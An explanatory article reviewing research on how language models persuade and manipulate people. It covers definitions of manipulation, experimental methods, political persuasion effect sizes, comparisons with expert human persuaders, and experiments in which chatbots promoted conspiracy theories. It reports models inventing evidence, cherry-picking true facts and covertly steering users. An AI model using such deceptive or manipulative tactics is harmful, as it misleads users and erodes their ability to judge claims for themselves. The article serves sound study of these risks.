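# Persuasion by language models and how groups of people can guard their judgement against it

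## What are persuasion and manipulation, and how is their effect measured?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of existing writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. People use these chatbots to look things up, draft letters and ask for advice, and sometimes their opinions change in the process. Researchers call this effect AI persuasion. They study it partly because a single company or campaign could hold such conversations with millions of people at once, and partly because a model can argue for a false claim as readily as for a true one.

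Early writing on the subject was largely speculative. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) collected cases in which chatbots had already changed beliefs, including that of a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's chatbot was sentient. They warned that very persuasive systems could cause people to lose control of their own future. Most of the present evidence comes from large randomised experiments done later.

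### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, whether the means are fair or unfair. Some writers use the word more narrowly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reserves it for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. The broad sense suits experiments better, because a shift in someone's answers looks the same whether a good argument or a trick caused it.

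El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, also define persuasion broadly and divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion works through relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. Coercion, where a threat leaves the person no real choice, falls into neither category.

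Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Most of the accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) define it as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. Each account fits some examples but not others. If manipulation is hidden influence, subliminal advertising counts but a teenager's nagging for a new phone does not, because the nagging is obvious. Defining it as trickery covers Iago's treatment of Othello but excludes plain peer pressure, which need not create any false belief.

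In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed an either-or definition, in which manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. For language models, manipulation can similarly be defined as influence that avoids people's scrutiny by deceiving them, hiding an aim or exploiting a weakness. (The scrutiny condition fits nagging awkwardly, though one could answer that a worn-down person has stopped weighing reasons.) *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) relies on the hidden aim alone, defining AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see.

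Many accounts also require the manipulator to intend something, which raises the question of whether software can manipulate at all. A program that tests many versions of a web page and keeps whichever sells most may settle on tactics that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers reply that manipulation doesn't require intention, while others blame the designer for taking too little care. Researchers can measure manipulative tactics without deciding what, if anything, the model intended, for example by counting uses of flattery, false authority or invented urgency in a transcript.

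### Three cases near the line

**An accurate but one-sided brief.** Suppose a model writes a case for a new tram line that gives correct figures but leaves out the running costs. If readers know that the brief argues for one side, they can discount it and look for the other side, so it is ordinary persuasion. If the same brief is presented as a neutral summary, readers can't see that it is meant to persuade them. If they finish it believing that trams cost little to run, it is also misleading content, which leads people towards a false belief through either false statements or a selection of true ones. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the features that can make a model's output manipulative.

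True facts can do great damage when they are presented selectively. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated the effect of more than 13,000 Facebook posts on Americans' willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine. According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), unflagged posts that encouraged doubt about the vaccine had 46 times the impact of posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false. The flagged posts were more persuasive to those who saw them, but far fewer people saw them. One of the most viewed unflagged posts was a true newspaper story about a doctor who died shortly after vaccination.

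Philosophers call a true statement chosen to imply something false a palter. For example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him last night. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition of lying, under which Mary has not lied because she believes what she said. Webber (2023) locates the deception in the conversational implicature, the further meaning a listener draws from a remark in its context.

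This one is clearly manipulation, since the remark works only by deceiving John. It is also hard to police. A chatbot could tell a patient that no trial has linked a drug to heart failure when no trial has looked for a link. A fact-checker checking each sentence would pass the claim because it is literally true, and an instruction to use only accurate statements would not forbid it.

**Honest advice with an undisclosed sponsor.** Burtell and Woodside imagined a user asking a chatbot companion what to get for dinner and receiving the name of a restaurant that pays for "airtime". Suppose the restaurant really is the best one nearby, so the user forms a true belief and eats well. Philosophical accounts disagree about whether this is manipulation. It is under accounts based on concealed intentions. The political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for fair democratic persuasion forbid appeals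 to reasons that the persuader does not accept, but an adviser who sincerely recommends the food meets that condition.

Under the working definition, hiding the payment was manipulation if the user would have given the advice less weight had they known about the payment, because hiding it then helped the advice escape their scrutiny. This is true even if the meal was good. If disclosure would have made no difference, the case for calling it manipulation is weak.

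Real conversations often mix persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and shames the client's body in the same session.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

The user in the sponsored dinner example ate well but may still have been wronged. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, which is the damage a tactic does to someone's ability to reason and choose for themselves, from outcome harm, which comes from the resulting belief or act.

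Manipulation and harmful outcomes can each occur without the other. Honest, well-reasoned advice may persuade a parent to give a child a nutritious meal that nobody knows the child is allergic to. A friend might manipulate a woman into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner. Many people would be glad of the result but still think honest persuasion would have been better.

The distinction affects what regulators look for and what researchers measure. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, which is a test of outcomes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 10,101 people. It measures process harm by how often a model used manipulative tactics, and uses changes in beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. These changes are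 only a proxy because ethics rules do not let experimenters inflict real harm on participants, and because a changed belief may result from fair argument as much as from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call the second measure "persuasive efficacy" and avoid calling it manipulative.

### Factual claims, political attitudes and group decisions

Researchers interpret a change of mind differently depending on the kind of question. Evidence can settle a factual question, such as whether a vaccine contains a microchip. When people move towards the false answer, they become less accurate, and researchers can measure how much accuracy they have lost.

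Political attitudes have no correct answer to score them against, so a shift in attitude doesn't by itself show harm or benefit. Suppose a person's support for a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, rises by ten points after a chat. That person may have learned something relevant or may have believed an invented statistic, and the measured shift would be the same. Judging the shift requires other evidence, such as the accuracy of the claims made in the chat. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured attitudes and separately had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample of claims, the model's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). Another useful measure is discernment,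 meaning that accurate content moves a person more than misleading content does.

Groups such as juries, committees and residents' meetings make many decisions. A deliberator is a person who weighs reasons to reach a judgement on a question, usually alongside others. A group decision is the single result that the members reach together by vote, consensus or some other rule.

Effects on individuals do not simply add up to an effect on the group. In an invented panel of five, members' support for a proposal is 80, 70, 54, 30 and 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, and anyone above 50 votes yes. The proposal passes three to two. If a chatbot lowers everyone's support by five points, the middle member falls to 49 and the proposal fails. Had that member started at 60, the same five points would have changed no votes. Discussion makes the group effect even harder to predict, because one member may pass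 on a bad argument and another may spot what is wrong with it.

### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence on individuals comes from one basic design, and Hackenburg and colleagues' study of 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom is a good example. Each participant received one political issue and rated their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned participants to different conditions. In the main condition, participants had a typed conversation of two to ten turns with a language model that tried to persuade them to take a particular side. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated the same statements again immediately afterwards.

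Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, measured or not. Any later difference between them must come from the treatment or from chance.

The comparison group matters because people often answer slightly differently the second time, whatever happens in between. Some have reconsidered the question, and others clicked carelessly the first time. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the control group used the same interface to chat about a neutral subject, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners, so that both groups talked to a chatbot. On one issue, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared language models with a short video of a human advocate as well as an unrelated placebo video. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group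 one-sided information cards on the topic. Their results therefore show what a conversation adds to reading slanted material, and should not be compared directly with those from a study whose control group discussed a neutral subject.

Researchers also guard against fooling themselves by preregistering their studies, which means publicly filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the results. Without preregistration, a team could run twenty comparisons and report only the one that showed an effect. Unplanned analyses are still useful, but they are weaker evidence, and careful authors label them as unplanned.

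A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. A narrow interval well away from zero is strong evidence of an effect. If the interval includes zero, the result is consistent with no effect.

The last safeguard is intent-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone assigned to the treatment with everyone assigned to the control, including people who never received the treatment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot add arguments about basic income whenever they fit the conversation, and 40% of the treatment group never saw one. Dropping those people would have spoiled the comparison, because users who chat about jobs and money see such arguments more often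 and may also differ from other users in their politics.

Velez and colleagues also estimated the message's effect on the people it reached. Assignment had raised the share of people who encountered the argument by 51 percentage points, so they divided the effect of assignment by 0.51 and got a figure about twice as large. This assumes that assignment could change views only through that exposure. The smaller figure is also useful because it measures the effect of the whole scheme.

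People who quit midway can also bias the results, because those annoyed by the chatbot may be the most likely to leave. In Hackenburg and colleagues' studies, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a condition. The researchers reran the analysis as though every dropout had kept their original opinion, and the main results held.

### One shift in two units

Suppose that 200 people rate their agreement with the statement "The city should close the old bridge to cars" from 0 to 100. Half then talk to a language model that argues for the closure, and the other half talk to the same model about gardening.

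| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge conversation | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Gardening conversation | 50 | 52 | +2 |

Average agreement in the control group rose by 2 points without any argument, so the model's effect is 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points (6 pp). A percentage-point effect is the shift in average agreement on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with a control group.

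Another team might ask the same question on a scale from 1 to 5, where a shift of 6 points is impossible. To compare the studies, researchers divide each shift by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average. If the first ratings of the bridge have a standard deviation of 24 points, the effect is 6 ÷ 24 = 0.25 standard deviations (SD). On the five-point scale, a shift of 0.3 points with a standard deviation of 1.2 is also 0.25 SD.

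The conversion depends on how much people's views vary. If people had agreed more closely about the bridge at the start, with a standard deviation of 12, the same 6 pp would have been 0.5 SD.

Percentages of people are another quantity, and are easy to confuse with pp. When Velez and colleagues had a chatbot argue openly about basic income in a single conversation, attitudes moved by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale, which is roughly 12 points on a scale of 0 to 100. In an unplanned analysis, they also treated one of the questions as a ballot, counting supporters as yes votes and everyone else as no votes. The share of yes votes moved by 21 percentage points. This figure is larger because many people were close to the line between no and yes, where a small change of opinion changes the vote.

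## How far can a language model move political views in one conversation?

In overt persuasion, a model openly argues for one side of a topic. On policy questions, a conversation of about ten minutes typically moves average agreement by around 10 percentage points. Models have also outperformed campaign advertisements and skilled human persuaders in direct comparisons. Views of famous election candidates are harder to shift. Most of the effect on policy views disappears within months.

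### Policy issues in the United Kingdom

The UK study by Hackenburg and colleagues is the broadest test so far. It covered 707 political issues, with a balance of left-leaning and right-leaning positions. The 19 models ranged from small ones that can run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced of early 2025. The published version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, reports 42,357 participants, many of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 responses.

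The average conversation raised agreement with the model's position by 9.4 percentage points. Among people who initially disagreed, the increase was 15.2 points. An opponent who began at 30 on the 100-point scale would end at about 45, still against the proposal. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and extra training would move opponents by 26.5 points, which would put the same person past the midpoint.

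Among the leading models, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025 had the largest effect, at 11.8 percentage points, followed by GPT-4.5 at 10.5 and Grok 3 at 9.1. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 8.6 points, so OpenAI's later training of the same model added about three points.

Much of the effect doesn't require a conversation. Some participants only read a 200-word message that GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 had written. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading its message, and talking to GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. This works out to a shift of about 7 percentage points from the messages and about 10 from the conversations.

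Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven. This suggests that many people are willing to continue such a conversation once they have started it, though getting them to start one without payment is a separate problem.

### Candidates in three elections

Most American voters had a settled opinion of Donald Trump by 2024, while many people have none on a particular tax or housing proposal. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could shift views of the candidates before that year's presidential election, and ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland in 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they randomly matched 2,306 US citizens with a model that argued for either Trump or Kamala Harris. They told the model to be respectful, rely on facts and acknowledge the other person's views. Participants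 knew it would try to persuade them.

The American effects were small. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The larger effect is roughly four times that of traditional advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections, though the comparison is approximate because those results came from different experiments with different people.

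Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Timing is unlikely to explain why these effects were larger than in the American experiment, since opinions usually harden as a vote approaches. The American experiment took place two months before polling day. According to Science in Poland, the Canadian one took place in the final week before the vote and the Polish one in the final two weeks.

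A more likely explanation is that Americans already had firmer views of their candidates. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade. The largest shift was among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The researchers could not randomly assign people to countries or elections, so other differences may also have contributed.

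A Trump supporter who moves four points towards Harris will usually still vote for Trump, so one of the journal's referees for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an earlier draft of the paper, asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. David Rand, a senior author, later said that about one in 25 respondents in the United States, and about one in ten in Canada and Poland, reported a change in their voting intentions (News Central TV, *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*).

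In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the social scientist Lisa Argyle explains that talking to the chatbot makes people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate. Swaying one voter in 25 could still decide a close election if everyone had such a conversation, but campaigns can't make voters talk to a chatbot.

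### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le compared chatbots with advertising in a single experiment. Their two studies had 19,145 participants in total. In August 2025, they asked some participants whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. One group talked to a chatbot that argued in favour, another watched a human advocate make the case in a 30-to-60-second video, and a third watched an unrelated video.

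The chatbots raised the share of people who expressed any support for the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the advocate's video raised it by 13.5. Both figures are changes in the share of people, unlike the 9.4 percentage points in the UK study.

On their other issue, a $15 minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used an estimate from their earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the two samples. The advertisement's estimated effect was 5.9 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. This second result is weaker evidence because it relies on the adjustment.

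The chatbots also had far more time to make their case. A typical conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot, while the video lasted a minute at most. The experiment therefore shows that a chat persuades more than a common type of campaign advertisement, but not that it persuades more per minute. Advertisements also reach people who would never agree to a political discussion.

Claude models had the largest effects and Grok the smallest. In the August study, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support for the immigration policy by 22.4 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 20.9, GPT-4.1 by 19.0 and Grok 4 by 18.8. Grok 4's effect was still clearly larger than the advertisement's.

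A second study in November 2025 tested newer models on 6,157 people, with each chatbot arguing against the participant's existing view. Averaged over the study's two issues, the effects were 18.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. These averages are imprecise because the effects varied widely between issues and sides. The estimates for the minimum wage alone were much more precise, and Claude's lead over Grok on that issue (16.7 points against 10.7) was too large to attribute to chance. These models are all at least a year old now, and their successors may rank differently.

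The chatbots moved people further towards the Democratic position than towards the Republican one. The pro-Harris chatbot also had the larger effect in the American election experiment. Models may argue the Democratic side better, or the people in these samples who started on the Republican side may be easier to move. Chen and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, because they had the chatbot argue for the side each participant opposed.

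### Models against paid and practised humans

A video can't answer a viewer's objections, so a live human should be a stronger rival. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, with four kinds of human persuader. Participants rated one of ten British policy positions, then had a typed conversation with a human or a model, without being told which. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral subject.

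The first persuaders were ordinary people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. To find talented amateurs, the researchers ran a four-round knockout tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited the best to compete against the models. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The last group were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations each in their careers.

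The researchers rewarded the humans for being persuasive. In each of the three groups (tournament winners, debaters and canvassers), the four best persuaders received prizes of between £250 and £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which would have been £15 if they had matched the model's effect. The debaters also chose the ten policy positions, picking the ones they expected to argue most persuasively.

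| Human persuaders | Pay, apart from the main prizes | Preparation | Humans' effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | £12 an hour, plus £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, plus about £8 a conversation | 4 days' notice and 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, plus about £8.50 a conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of live practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
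| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, plus about £10 a conversation | 16 hours of paid preparation and 7 hours of live practice in total | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The models moved people's views by about 13 percentage points, nearly three times as far as the laypeople did and about one and a half times as far as the uncoached debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

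Coaching helped the debaters only a little, if at all. In two four-hour sessions, they could talk to the model that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 pp, which could easily be chance. In the same analysis, the model's lead was 6.0 pp before coaching and 4.1 pp after. (The 4.6 pp in the table comes from a different calculation that also includes the canvassers' study.) The lead disappeared only when the researchers limited the model to human typing speed and message length.

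Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two studies, because an average can hide an exceptional individual. The most persuasive person was a coached debater, whose estimated effect of 9.9 pp was 4.0 pp below the models'. The method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, so it might hide an unusually persuasive person. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the models' average. About 16 would have been above it by chance if every human had equalled the models.

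### Giving real money

Changing an answer on a survey takes participants almost no effort, and a model that is good at changing answers may be no better than others at prompting action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports that conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The combinations of model and instructions that changed attitudes most did not tend to produce the most signatures.

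For this reason, the comparison with human experts included a test of whether people would donate money. Hackenburg and colleagues chose Save the Children because the canvassers' firm knew the charity well, having raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen canvassers and the model Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade participants to donate. Every participant then received a £1 bonus and could give away any part of it.

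The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat. Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, which is 14.7 pence more than the canvassers did, or 14.7% of the bonus (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). More people gave something after talking to Claude, and those who gave donated more.

The model's effect was more than three times that of the canvassers, a wider relative gap than the one on political attitudes. But participants were only giving away part of an unexpected pound, which is much easier than committing to a monthly payment from a bank account. We can't tell from this experiment whether the same gap would appear with monthly payments.

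### How long the change lasts

When researchers followed up some participants about a month later, part of the effect remained. In the UK study of 707 issues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect was still present, as was about a third of the effect on views of Trump and Harris in another study.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people who had talked to models, debaters or other human persuaders, and 2,782 of them rated the policy positions again. Among these people, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The models' lead had shrunk to 1.5 points but was still detectable.

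The effect on donations did not last even that long. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, participants received another £1 bonus. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

Participants in all these experiments may simply have given the answers researchers seemed to want. The lasting change in attitudes is some evidence against this, because people who were only being polite would have little reason to give the same answer months later. However, the remaining effect of 1.9 percentage points shows only that some of the original change was real. It doesn't show how much of the other 11 points was real change that faded and how much was politeness.

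The follow-up was not preregistered, and about a third of the participants did not return for it. People returned at similar rates whether they had talked to a human or a model, so dropout is less likely to explain the models' remaining lead. No one yet knows whether repeated conversations would keep the effect from fading.

### Why earlier studies found little difference

A year before these results, the evidence suggested that models and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that models had an advantage over humans of 0.02 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). This figure compares models with humans, so the models could still have changed people's minds.

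The results behind the average also varied a good deal, with models more persuasive in some studies and humans in others. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that about three-quarters of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance.

The change since then is partly due to better models. Five of the twelve comparisons in the meta-analysis used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are several generations old. The format has also changed, from a single written message in seven of the comparisons to conversations in the newer experiments. The UK study tested this difference directly and found that conversation adds about three points.

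Format cannot explain the whole change, though. Nearly half of the participants in the meta-analysis came from an earlier project by Chen, Kalla, Le and others, in which people talked with a Claude model. That project found no significant difference between the model and human-made campaign messages. When Chen, Kalla and Le used a very similar set-up with newer models, the models were more persuasive than the campaign messages. This is the best evidence that improvements in the models account for part of the change.

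Other early results were mixed. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025), people answered a quiz while a human or a model tried to influence their choices in live conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than humans who were paid to persuade, but its influence declined over repeated interactions while the humans' did not. The results also depended on the model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither conversation nor tailoring a message to the reader was clearly better than one generic message. Detecting a gain of three points takes a large sample, so this result does not rule out a gain that small.

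Hackenburg and colleagues found that language models were more persuasive than every group of people they had selected for skill and paid well to win, though the models' lead was largest over ordinary laypeople. Weak human opposition therefore doesn't explain the newer findings.

### Paid volunteers, typed messages and strangers

Researchers paid people to have all of these conversations. One referee of the American election study suggested that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments, and that voters in a real campaign would be more distracted and more cynical. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) adds that few people may choose to sustain a demanding political discussion in everyday life. Velez and colleagues tested hidden persuasion during more ordinary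 chatbot use, and found that eight weeks of it had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

The medium may also have favoured the models. Human persuaders had to type, could not paste in prepared answers and could not begin a reply while waiting for the other person's message. A canvasser on a doorstep can use tone of voice, facial expression and silence. It is unclear how much these would help, because some large studies have found that political messages are only slightly more persuasive as video than as text.

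The human persuaders were strangers to the people they were trying to convince. Much everyday persuasion takes place between people who already trust each other, such as friends, relatives, colleagues, or patients and their doctors, and no debater could build that trust in 14 minutes. The experiments did not test whether a model could out-argue someone the listener already knows.

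## Can a language model make people believe false claims?

Researchers can test whether people are easier to persuade of true claims than of false ones. If they were, more persuasive models would tend to leave people better informed, even if some operators wanted to mislead them. In the largest set of experiments on this question, models arguing for a conspiracy theory shifted the beliefs of people who were unsure about it roughly as much as models arguing against it. People seem to resist false arguments better when they already feel sure of the answer.

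### The 2024 debunking study

This research began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, and the model replied with counter-evidence fitted to what they had written. Belief fell by about 20%, and the drop lasted at least two months. The result suggested that earlier corrections had been too weak or too general. Many psychologists had thought instead that such beliefs resist evidence because they meet emotional needs.

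The model had been arguing for the truth. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

In June 2026 *Science* attached a warning to the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis did not apply the screening rules as the paper described them, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The three researchers told the journal that a corrected analysis gives results in the same direction and of similar size. *Science* was then evaluating those results.

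Other evidence supports the main finding. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). In *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, an experiment with 955 people, the effect did not depend on participants knowing they were talking to a machine. A further experiment, *Just the facts*, found that the effect persisted under most changes to the conversation.

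### Arguing for the theory instead

A model that can argue people out of a conspiracy theory might also argue them into one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. In the paper, "debunking" means arguing against a theory and "bunking" means arguing for it.

Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. A model condensed the theory into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a bunking or a debunking chatbot. In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed both chatbots to invent evidence. Participants could send up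 to ten messages and then rated the same sentence again.

Starting with unsure people makes the comparison fair because their belief can rise or fall. Belief has little room to rise among convinced believers or to fall among firm sceptics, and the two groups differ in many other ways. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used GPT-4o as OpenAI had released it. Both versions promoted the theory in 97% of bunking conversations, so the safeguards made almost no difference. A later experiment used newer models from four companies.

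| Model | Change in belief after bunking | Change in belief after debunking | False claims when bunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

For GPT-4o, the difference between the two directions was small enough that it could be due to chance. The confidence intervals are consistent with debunking having an average advantage of at most about one point in the first experiment and four in the second.

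These experiments had no control group that chatted about an unrelated topic, because earlier work had found almost no change in such groups. If people's ratings had risen by one point without any argument, the true effects in the first experiment would be 12.6 points for bunking and 13.1 for debunking. The gap between the two conditions would still be about 26 points.

Most of what GPT-4o told people in favour of the theories was accurate. In the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. Much of the persuasion seems to have come from real facts chosen to suggest a false conclusion. Telling the model to use only accurate claims weakened bunking considerably, though some of the effect remained.

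### Small shifts and large ones

Quite different individual changes can produce the same average shift. The average is 12 points if ten people each move by 12, and also if three of them move by 40 and the other seven don't move at all.

In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while bunking moved 7% that far. Bunking more often produced small increases in belief, leaving people with the sense that there might be something in the theory. Debunking led a smaller number of people to give the theory up almost entirely. The newer models showed the same pattern.

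Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing these larger changes of mind. But the scale could explain part of the difference. Participants started at 55 on average, which left room for a 40-point fall, but a 40-point rise would have taken them to 95, close to certainty. Anyone who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points at all.

### How people rated the misleading model

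In the first experiment, people rated the bunking chatbot's arguments as stronger than the debunking chatbot's (4.11 against 3.84 on a five-point scale), even though the bunking chatbot misled them. They also said that it gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10) and found it more collaborative. They rated the two chatbots as about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but slightly more after bunking.

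One likely reason is that participants had picked theories they found partly believable, so the bunking chatbot agreed with their suspicions while the debunking one contradicted them. The second experiment produced similar ratings, although its difference in trust could be due to chance. One pooled result in the paper shows higher ratings for debunking, which conflicts with these figures and with the paper's summary.

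### Newer models

Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 changed beliefs more than GPT-4o did, in both directions. This may be partly because they are better models, but they also wrote much more, about 2,580 words per conversation compared with 820 to 1,250 for GPT-4o. Their participants were also about ten years younger on average than those in the first two experiments.

Truth had no general advantage among these three models. Claude was more effective at bunking, Gemini was more effective at debunking, and Grok was about equally effective at both. Inventing more evidence did not obviously make a model more persuasive. Claude made the smallest share of false claims and raised belief the most, though three models are too few to establish a pattern. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to bunk or argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14.0 points among people whose chatbot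 was instructed to raise it.

### What people would post

Participants in the experiment with newer models also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking had a clear advantage on these measures. After debunking, the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2 points.

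Bunking had much less effect than debunking. Claude and Grok each raised the share of people who would post in support by just under nine percentage points, slightly short of statistical significance, and Gemini produced no reliable change. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking moved posts about three times as far as bunking. This difference remained even among people whose private belief had not moved in the chatbot's direction.

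People may be more careful about what they say in public, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. That would slow the spread of a false belief. The posts were hypothetical, though, to avoid spreading conspiracy theories. Someone who keeps a new belief private can also still act on it, and friends who might have corrected it never hear it.

### Undoing the false belief

Everyone in the bunking condition received a correction before leaving. They first read a notice that the AI might have used false or invented information. Then they talked to a second chatbot, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim.

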